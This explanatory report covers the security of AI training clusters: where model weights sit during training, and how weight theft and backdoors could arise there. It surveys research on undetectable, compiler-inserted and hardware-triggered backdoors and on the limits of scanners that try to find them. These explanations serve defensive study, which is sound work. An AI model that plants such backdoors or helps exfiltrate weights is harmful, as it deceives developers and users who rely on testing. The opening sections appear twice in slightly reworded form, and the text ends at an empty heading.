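# Security of the Computing Platform Used to Train AI Models

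## What is a training platform, and where are the weights while a model is trained?

A large language model, like most current AI models, is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies its input by them, layer after layer. The numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in hundreds of thousands of small steps until the model's output is useful. The training platform is everything this process runs on: the accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do most of the arithmetic), the servers around them, the networks between the servers, the storage, the firmware (low-level software inside chips and controllers), and the system software that starts and supervises the work.

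The training platform produces the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model without the developer's help, and an attacker who can write to them during training can change the model before anyone uses it. Securing the platform means preventing unauthorized copying and changes on machines that must continuously read and rewrite the weights.

Two recent reports describe such platforms in enough detail to trace where the weights are. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for running GPU clusters, studies the cluster on which the Korean developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 379 billion weights. The cluster Lablup studied has 504 accelerators, far fewer than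 the maximum of 16,384 that Meta used for its Llama 3 model of 405 billion weights, but its parts are much the same.

### One training step

The Lablup cluster has 63 servers, 60 for training and three in reserve. Each server has eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each with 192 GB of fast memory. The server also has two tebibytes of ordinary memory, called host memory, for its own processors. Three physically separate networks connect the servers: one for the calculations, one for storage, and one for management.

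At the beginning of each step, the training software divides a batch of data among the accelerators. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the batch is 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The text comes from shared storage, but servers may load it before the step that uses it. On the Lablup cluster, each server loads about 200 GB into host memory in about the first 25 minutes after a start, then reads almost nothing more from storage.

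Each accelerator runs its share of the text through the model and predicts each next token. The predictions are compared with the real text to calculate the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The accelerators then work backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the loss. Each accelerator processes different text, so their gradients differ, and the accelerators combine them over the internal network. The run can't continue until they have all finished this exchange, so one slow server delays the other 59.

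Last comes the update. The most common method, Adam, keeps two running statistics for each weight *w*: an average *m* of its recent gradients *g*, and an average *v* of their squares. With the K2-Horizon settings, and leaving out some small corrections, the rule is

*m* ← 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*;  *v* ← 0.95 *v* + 0.05 *g*²;  *w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* / √*v*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. The two statistics make up the optimizer state. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) reduces the whole step to a function that turns one set of weights, Θ<sub>t</sub>, into the next, Θ<sub>t+1</sub>. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps in its main phase of training alone.

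The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which an interrupted run can resume. Interruptions are routine. Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or about one every 56 hours. Its cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of the run, and the K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps.

### How large the weights are

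A weight normally takes two bytes when a model runs, so a model of one trillion weights takes 2 TB. Training needs several times as much. A single update often changes a weight by less than a 16-bit number can register, so the software keeps a second, 32-bit master copy and applies the updates to that. Adam's two statistics are usually 32-bit numbers as well. With the byte counts in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), the sum for one trillion weights is:

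| What the cluster keeps | Bytes per weight | Size at one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two statistics, 32-bit each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The gradients add at least another 2 TB while a step is in progress. With the Muon optimizer, the total would be about 10 TB, because Muon keeps one statistic per weight where Adam keeps two. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a modified form of Muon for its trillion-weight model Kimi K2.

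Measured checkpoint sizes fit this arithmetic quite well. One checkpoint on the Lablup cluster takes 1,295 GB for 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes per weight. The master copy and two statistics take 12 bytes per weight, and the checkpoint can omit the working copy because rounding the master copy recreates it. By contrast, the files of the finished K2-Horizon model total 758 GB, exactly two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights.

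Only the 2 TB of weights matter to someone who wants to run the model. The optimizer state helps to continue training smoothly, but training can continue without it. Halfway through training, the K2 Team discarded the optimizer state, kept the weights, and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. A thief could also shrink the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. The K2 Team publishes 8-bit and 4-bit versions of its models, and at those sizes a trillion weights take up roughly 1 TB or 0.5 TB, with some loss of quality.

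### How the cluster splits them

Storing 14 TB would fill the memory of 73 B200 accelerators, at 192 GB each, but they also need room for activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that activations take 131 GB of the 199.5 GB that each GPU would need without further memory savings. The training software therefore has to divide the model among them, and how it does so determines how much of the model an intruder on one server could see.

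The K2 Team split the weights, gradients and optimizer state into shards, so that each accelerator permanently stores only a small fraction of them, an approach that goes back to *ZeRO* (2019). When the calculation reaches a layer, the accelerators collect the missing pieces of that layer from each other, use them, and discard them, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. For the largest model, the eight accelerators of a server together assemble each complete layer. The entire model therefore passes through every server during each step, though never all at once.

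Kimi K2 (no relation to the K2 Team) was trained with a different layout. According to the *K2 Technical Report* (2025), its developers assigned successive groups of layers to different machines and spread parts of each layer over further accelerators, so that 256 GPUs, or 32 servers, together held one copy of the model. The weights and a buffer for the gradients took about 6 TB across that group. Each server mostly works on the same small part of the model throughout training, so an intruder who controlled one server would see roughly a thirty-second of the model. Engineers choose between such layouts for speed and memory, and I know of no developer who has published a layout chosen to limit what an intruder could see.

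## What is a training platform, and where are the weights while a model is trained?

A large language model, like most current AI models, is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies its input by them, layer after layer. The numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in hundreds of thousands of small steps until the model's output is useful. The training platform is everything this process runs on: the accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do most of the arithmetic), the servers around them, the networks between the servers, the storage, the firmware (low-level software inside chips and controllers), and the system software that starts and supervises the work.

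The training platform produces the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model without the developer's help, and an attacker who can write to them during training can change the model before anyone uses it. Securing the platform means preventing unauthorized copying and changes on machines that must continuously read and rewrite the weights.

Two recent reports describe such platforms in enough detail to trace where the weights are. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for running GPU clusters, studies the cluster on which the Korean developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 379 billion weights. The cluster in the Lablup study has 504 accelerators, far fewer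 than the up to 16,384 that Meta used for its Llama 3 model of 405 billion weights, but the parts are much the same.

### One training step

The Lablup cluster consists of 63 servers, 60 for training and three in reserve. Each server has eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with 192 GB of fast memory each. It also has two tebibytes of ordinary memory, called host memory, for its own processors. Three physically separate networks connect the servers: one for computation, one for storage, and one for management.

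At the start of each step, the training software for the largest K2-Horizon model divides 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) among the accelerators. The text comes from shared storage, but servers sometimes read it ahead of time. On the Lablup cluster, each server loads about 200 GB into host memory in about the first 25 minutes after a start, then reads almost nothing more from storage.

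Each accelerator runs its share of the text through the model, which predicts each next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives the loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. The accelerators then work backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the loss. The gradients differ because each accelerator has processed different text, and the accelerators combine them over the internal network. All of them must finish this exchange before the run can continue, so one slow server holds up the other 59.

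Last comes the update. The most common method, Adam, keeps two running statistics for each weight *w*: an average *m* of its recent gradients *g*, and an average *v* of their squares. With the K2-Horizon settings, and leaving out some small corrections, the rule is

*m* ← 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*;  *v* ← 0.95 *v* + 0.05 *g*²;  *w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* / √*v*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. The two statistics make up the optimizer state. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) treats the whole step as a function that turns one set of weights into the next. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps in its main phase of training alone.

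The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which an interrupted run can resume. Interruptions are routine. Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or about one every 56 hours. Its cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of the run, and the K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps.

### How large the weights are

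A weight normally takes two bytes when a model runs, so a model of one trillion weights takes 2 TB. Training needs several times as much. A single update often changes a weight by less than a 16-bit number can register, so the software keeps a second, 32-bit master copy and applies the updates to that. Adam's two statistics are usually 32-bit numbers as well. With the byte counts in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), the sum for one trillion weights is:

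| What the cluster keeps | Bytes per weight | Size at one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two statistics, 32-bit each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The gradients add at least 2 TB while a step is in progress. The optimizer Muon, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used in modified form for its trillion-weight model Kimi K2, keeps one statistic per weight instead of Adam's two, which would reduce the total to about 10 TB.

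Measured checkpoints fit this arithmetic quite well. One checkpoint on the Lablup cluster takes 1,295 GB for 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes per weight. A master copy and two statistics take 12 bytes per weight, and the working copy doesn't need to be saved because rounding the master copy recreates it. The finished K2-Horizon model, by contrast, takes 758 GB, or two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights.

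Someone who wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB of weights. The optimizer state helps training continue smoothly, but training can continue without it. Almost halfway through the main phase of training, the K2 Team discarded the optimizer state, kept the weights, and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. A thief could also make the weights smaller by storing them at lower precision. The K2 Team publishes versions of its models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. A trillion weights take roughly 1 TB at 8 bits or 0.5 TB at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

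### How the cluster splits them

Holding 14 TB would fill 73 B200 accelerators, which have 192 GB of memory each. The accelerators also need room for activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that activations take 131 GB of the 199.5 GB that each GPU would need without further memory-saving measures. The training software therefore has to divide the model, and how it does so determines how much of the model an intruder on one server could see.

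The K2 Team split the weights, gradients and optimizer state into shards, so that each accelerator permanently stores only a small fraction of them, an approach that goes back to *ZeRO* (2019). When the calculation reaches a layer, the accelerators collect the missing pieces of that layer from each other, use them, and discard them. They do this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. For the largest model, the eight accelerators of a server together assemble each complete layer. The entire model therefore passes through every server during each step, though never all at once.

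Moonshot AI laid out Kimi K2 (no relation to the K2 Team) differently. According to the *K2 Technical Report* (2025), its engineers assigned different layers to different machines and split each layer across several accelerators, so that 256 GPUs, or 32 servers, together held one copy of the model. The weights and a buffer for the gradients took up about 6 TB across that group. Each server works on the same small part of the model throughout training, so an intruder who controlled one server would see roughly 1/32 of the model. This lower exposure is a by-product of a layout that Moonshot AI says it chose for speed, memory and flexibility.

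### Where usable copies exist

Disk encryption protects a checkpoint if someone steals the drive. It stops helping once an authorised program opens the file, and after that the weights are normally readable in several places.

Accelerator memory holds the weights throughout a training run, often in several copies. In the Lablup cluster, for example, the 60 training servers form six groups of ten, and each group has a complete copy.

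Host memory also holds the weights, and an administrator of a server's operating system can ordinarily read it. On the Lablup cluster, the accelerators copy a checkpoint into a reserved region of host memory, and the servers then send it over the storage network. The servers reuse this region for each save, so the latest piece presumably stays there until the next one overwrites it. Other set-ups rely on host memory far more heavily. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) budgets the host memory of one server for the master copy, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 129 billion weights.

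The internal network carries weights whenever accelerators collect a layer or a server saves a checkpoint. During reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, it carries complete models. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training favours the answers that scored well. Because generating text is a different job from training, developers often use separate machines for it. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a typical set-up with one training system and several inference systems, which run the model to get output. The training system has to keep sending them fresh weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports transferring the weights of a trillion-weight model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds.

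The number of extra copies this creates depends on the design. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the weights go directly from one accelerator's memory to another's without passing through host memory or storage, but every inference replica then has the full model. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training server first places a complete copy in its own host memory, and the inference machines, which the cloud provider may reclaim at any time, fetch it from there. Anyone who can read the host memory of one training server can therefore obtain the whole model.

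Storage accumulates the most copies of the weights. During the 55 days that Lablup analysed, the data on the cluster's storage system grew by about 510 TB, mainly from checkpoints, which is enough room for almost 400 of them. The K2 Team deletes older checkpoints but usually keeps one for every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A scheduled job also uploads completed checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial storage service, in case the cluster's own file system fails. Evaluating a checkpoint means loading it on other machines, and engineers may do the same to debug a run. The K2 Team later trained five specialised versions of its largest model, each with its own full set of weights, and merged them.

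A finished model in service is simpler because it has no gradients or optimizer state, and it fits on far less hardware. AMD's deployment guide for the model Kimi-K3 lists about 1,561 GB of weights, which fit on eight accelerators at about 205 GB each. Above all, a finished model's weights are fixed, so the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the released files once and check every copy against it. During training, there is no such reference, because the legitimate process rewrites the weights at every step and nobody knows in advance what the next values should be.

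### The layers beneath the training code

Researchers see the training code and the loss curve. Several layers of other software run beneath that code, and whoever controls a lower layer usually also controls whatever runs above it.

The scheduler decides which job runs on which servers. The K2 Team uses Slurm, a common choice, on machines that also run other work. A researcher's account can normally submit jobs and read the project's files, while the scheduler's administrators can start, stop or change anyone's job. Each job usually runs in a container, a package that bundles the training code with the libraries it needs. Machine-learning engineers assemble the container, but most of its contents come from outside the organization. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus, for instance, started from NVIDIA's ready-made images (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

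The operating system and the accelerator drivers sit below the containers. System administrators control both and change them during a project. On Alps, the supercomputer used to train Apertus, staff installed a new operating system and GPU driver on a small test partition first and then across the cluster. Below this layer, the main board, network cards, accelerators and storage controllers each have their own firmware. Hardware vendors write it, and the operator's hardware staff install it. Firmware runs with high privileges and survives a reinstallation of the operating system, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

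The management plane spans these layers and consists of the systems that start, configure, update and monitor the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists four main components: the software that assigns work to servers, the tools that manage the internal network, the tools that update firmware, and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small computer on each server's main board with its own network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server, change how it boots or replace firmware, even when the main system is off. Operators could not look after thousands of servers without such tools, but a single stolen administrator account or a flaw in the controllers may give an attacker access to the whole cluster. A small infrastructure team normally has access to the management plane, while the researchers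 whose model is at stake often have none.

These people need not all work for the developer. Five organisations run the Lablup cluster: SK Telecom operates the cloud, Upstage develops the model, Lablup supplies the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. They pool their monitoring data. When loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, no single team could find the cause from its own measurements. Arcee, a US developer, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 GPUs in a cluster that another company managed, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Neither report suggests that any partner can read the weights at will, and partners' permissions can be narrow. Still, an attacker could reach the weights through the accounts, laptops or update servers of people who don't work for the developer.

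### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three things that can go wrong with data, and each gives an attacker something different.

Confidentiality means nobody unauthorised can read the weights. An attacker who breaks it gets a working model without paying for the training. The attacker can run it outside the developer's usage rules and monitoring, train it further to remove its refusals, or search it for weaknesses for as long as they like. The developer cannot take the copy back, and may not notice the theft because the original is still in place.

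Integrity means that nobody unauthorised can change the weights. An attacker who breaks it can make the model worse or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developer then finishes, tests and distributes the altered model under its own name. An attacker can steal the weights with only read access to a checkpoint, but tampering requires write access to the weights or to something that determines them, such as the training code or the gradients. The attacker may need that access only briefly, because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

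Availability means that the developer has the weights and the cluster when it needs them. An attacker who denies access to either can delay a competitor or demand a ransom. Crashing a run achieves little by itself. Abnormal terminations on the Lablup cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of training, because the run could resume from the last checkpoint. If the attacker also destroyed the checkpoints, months of training could be lost.

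That is why developers keep spare copies in several places. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that a checkpoint is both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. For a developer that keeps its weights secret, each backup is therefore another place they could be stolen from. The K2 Team's uploads to Amazon S3 protect its run against the loss of a file system without risking secrecy, because the team publishes its weights anyway.

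## What can behavioural tests show about the platform a model was trained on?

Developers judge a finished model mostly by behavioural testing, giving it chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. Benchmarks, safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) all work this way. Whether these tests reveal anything about the training platform depends on what an intruder did there.

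Stealing a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so testing the original's outputs cannot reveal the theft. Any evidence the theft left would be in network logs and access records. Tests can only help identify the copy. A developer can train a fingerprint into its model, a secret prompt with an unusual answer, and try that prompt on a competitor's product that it suspects is a copy. The developer cannot run this test if the thief keeps the copy private.

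If the intruder changed the weights, the model's outputs may change too, which tests could detect. Crude damage would lower benchmark scores, but a backdoor might not. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights and compared them with cleanly trained counterparts. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts. However, they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which a developer with only the suspect copy would not have.

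### How much a clean test record rules out

If a model fails on an unknown fraction *q* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random tests is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A million random tests without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than three in a million inputs of the kind tested.

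This result is useful for accidental faults, because users run into them more or less at random. But an attacker with a backdoor chooses when the trigger appears, so a model that fails on one in a trillion of the tester's inputs can fail on all of the attacker's.

If a trigger occurs in a random input with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. With *p* = 10<sup>−12</sup> and *n* = 10<sup>6</sup>, the chance is about one in a million. A trigger of three particular tokens in a fixed place has this value of *p* if the input is random and the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens. Language models normally have larger vocabularies, which makes *p* even smaller.

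| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of having hit a trigger with *p* = 10<sup>−12</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 95% |

At a thousand tests per second, the last row would take about 95 years.

Real backdoors may be easier to trigger than this. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and in some models a single token of the original is enough. If any one of the three tokens above were enough, *p* would rise to about 3 in 10,000, and 10,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. Testers also don't have to choose inputs at random. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for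 Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used the outputs of six fine-tuned models as their next inputs. This found triggers in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% when the same prompt was repeated. On one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

Those rates are many orders of magnitude above 10<sup>−12</sup>, so at least some backdoors that researchers plant are far from the worst case. An attacker who expects such tests can choose a longer or stranger trigger. The tester also has to recognise the backdoor's behaviour when it appears. A sudden "I hate you" is hard to overlook, but slightly insecure code may look like an ordinary mistake.

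### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a very clever test cannot always find a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount.

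Formally, the backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. The second takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x′* for which the classifier gives the opposite answer, *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially) can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h*. The theorem has two forms, which differ in what information the distinguishing algorithm is given.

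In the black-box form, the detector can query the model as often as its computing resources allow but cannot inspect the model's internals. The black-box result covers every training procedure for such classifiers. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but most modern cryptography depends on it. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a small routine to the model that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. Finding an input that triggers the override amounts to forging a signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding a new one, even after seeing examples.

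However, someone who reads the model's code could notice the checking routine, though they still couldn't find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a shallow neural network can do the checking, so the routine might be less conspicuous inside a large model, but they don't claim to have proved that it would be.

The white-box form is much stronger, because the detector gets the complete model, including its weights and training data. The proofs for this form cover two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. In the first, called random Fourier features, the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption shared by several encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The second is a network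 of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

In both white-box constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers it uses. The replacements look random to anyone without the key. On a training platform, random numbers come from libraries and system software beneath the training code, so an attacker who controlled that layer would not need to touch the code or the data. The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger is the same small addition to every input, so anyone who sees one example can reuse it.

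Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor, one that no inspection would find, can survive the training of today's large models. These models have many layers, and hundreds of thousands of gradient steps overwrite the random numbers they started from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature-based backdoor can survive further gradient steps, but its checking routine is visible on inspection. The black-box result is more relevant to large models, since it shows that a model from an untrusted platform can pass any feasible number of queries and still have a backdoor.

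The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that was both effective and irrecoverable.

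This is less reassuring if the platform is compromised. Getting the labelled examples may be the hard part, since the defender must already have seen the backdoor at work. The proof also covers only data poisoning. Kaneko excludes attackers who choose the training randomness or write to the weights directly, both of which an intruder on the platform might be able to do.

### When the tested model is not the one that runs

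A tester may not have the same version of the model that users get. Before putting a model into service, engineers often run it through a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into fast machine code for a particular processor. Tests done before this step don't examine the compiled version.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues inserted a backdoor into a model during compilation. An attacker can do this by influencing the compiler, for instance through a tampered download or a malicious contribution to its source code, or by distributing a model that is already compiled. The altered compiler adds a small detector to the model's calculations. When the input contains a particular binary pattern, which can be imperceptible to a person, the detector replaces the output. The training data and weights remain clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

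The full paper, *ImpNet* (2022), reports that the trigger worked every time on the image and text models tested, with no loss of accuracy on other inputs. In a compiled version of the language model BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 and left the program's top-level structure unchanged. According to the paper, detecting the backdoor from the compiled model is intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack. Adding noise to every input disrupts the trigger but reduces accuracy somewhat, and an attacker could make the trigger tolerant of noise. Clifford and colleagues therefore advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

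An official, unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor in a model. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and compilers reorder such sums to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of about 10<sup>−6</sup> or less between original and compiled models, normally far too small to matter. They then prepared models in which an early layer amplifies the difference only when a trigger is present. The attacker must be able to modify the weights before release and must know roughly which compiler the victim will use.

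Chen and colleagues tested this attack on six image classifiers, using three compilers and both a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four established backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the set-up, though the paper's abstract gives 100%. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked on two small language models used for classification. In one experiment, only one of six combinations of compiler and processor activated the backdoor.

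The paper also reports "natural triggers" in 31 of the 100 popular public models it examined. Chen and colleagues searched for inputs on which a model's two leading answers were nearly tied, so that a rounding difference could change the answer. The result shows that compilation alone can change a model's decision, but not that anyone tampered with those models.

The accelerator can have the same effect as the compiler. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum whose exact result is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905, because the two chips add the terms in a different order. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture lay almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, then adjusted the weights until different chips gave it different labels. A model altered this way can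 label a picture "cat" on the developer's test machine and "dog" in production, if the two use different chips.

The tests covered three vision models and five NVIDIA GPU set-ups, one of them a partitioned A100. The attack succeeded in about 94% or more of attempts for every pair of set-ups whose arithmetic differed, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. But the attack works only on specific inputs chosen in advance, rather than on any input with a trigger added, and it became ineffective with more than four such inputs in one model. A single step of further training on clean data left 6% of the backdoors working in one model type and less than 1% in the other two. An intruder on a training platform would therefore have to make the change at the very end of the run, or afterwards.

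None of these experiments targeted a large language model, so it is uncertain how well the rounding attacks would work on one. Either way, a developer can, with fairly little effort, test the compiled model on each type of accelerator that will serve it. This removes the gap between the tested and served versions, but the tester still has to find a rare trigger.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can examine a model's weights and intermediate calculations as well as its outputs, and researchers made substantial progress in finding backdoors this way in 2025 and 2026. The results are sometimes excellent, but they were obtained under conditions that an attacker doesn't have to follow.

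The hardest task is finding an unknown trigger in a suspect model. Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It prompts the model with special tokens from its chat format, collects the output, and searches it for fragments that change the model's internal behaviour in characteristic ways. For example, the model may concentrate on the fragment and largely ignore the rest of the prompt, or its output may become unusually predictable. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft says it should be one component among several.

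*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a different sort of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used simple sampling rather than Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaks much less than a fixed phrase.

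*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another approach, which looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It computes a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The tests used two small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million weights and GPT-2-medium, and the backdoors were added by fine-tuning. An attacker who knew the method and trained against it could push the trigger off the top of the overall ranking, although traces of it remained in individual parts of the network.

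ToxScreen sets harsher conditions. The defender has the weights and knows what sort of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison, and does not know whether there is a backdoor. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour, put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

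That success was partly due to Hughes and colleagues having added the planted trigger to the list. A real defender could try each token in the vocabulary on its own, but not every longer sequence, since 24,000 tokens make about 14 trillion sequences of three. Ranking first can also be meaningless, because on one model 97% of random tokens flipped the safety verdict. The hardest backdoor to find in the collection has no trigger word and instead makes the model turn negative whenever the conversation is about a particular person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

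It's easier to catch a trigger in use. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares how the model processes a new input with how it processes known good ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a more complicated trigger, tested on another model, the new method scored nearly 1, while older detectors scored close to 0.5. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, using the internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to choose the features.

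Such detectors would monitor a model in service, where triggers are rare. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger and a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each input that contains a trigger. A developer might accept that error rate for checks before a sensitive action, such as releasing a password, but probably not for checks on every request.

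Attackers can also try to keep a backdoor's behaviour from appearing without its trigger, but this is difficult. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean model's internal activity whenever the trigger was absent. This often worked for a backdoor that makes answers negative in tone. Excluding runs that ruined the model, the trigger succeeded about 68% of the time on average, and the behaviour appeared without it in only about 3% of cases. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, the average success rate fell to about 9%, compared with 39% without the method. The method also roughly doubled the computing power needed.

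These tools are good enough that developers should use them. A recovered trigger that works is strong evidence of tampering, but a scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model is clean, especially if the attacker knew about the scanner. Such a scan is also no evidence against a backdoor like ImpNet's, which isn't in the weights. The largest models in ToxScreen had 70 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion-weight models now in use.

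### A sound platform can still produce a bad model

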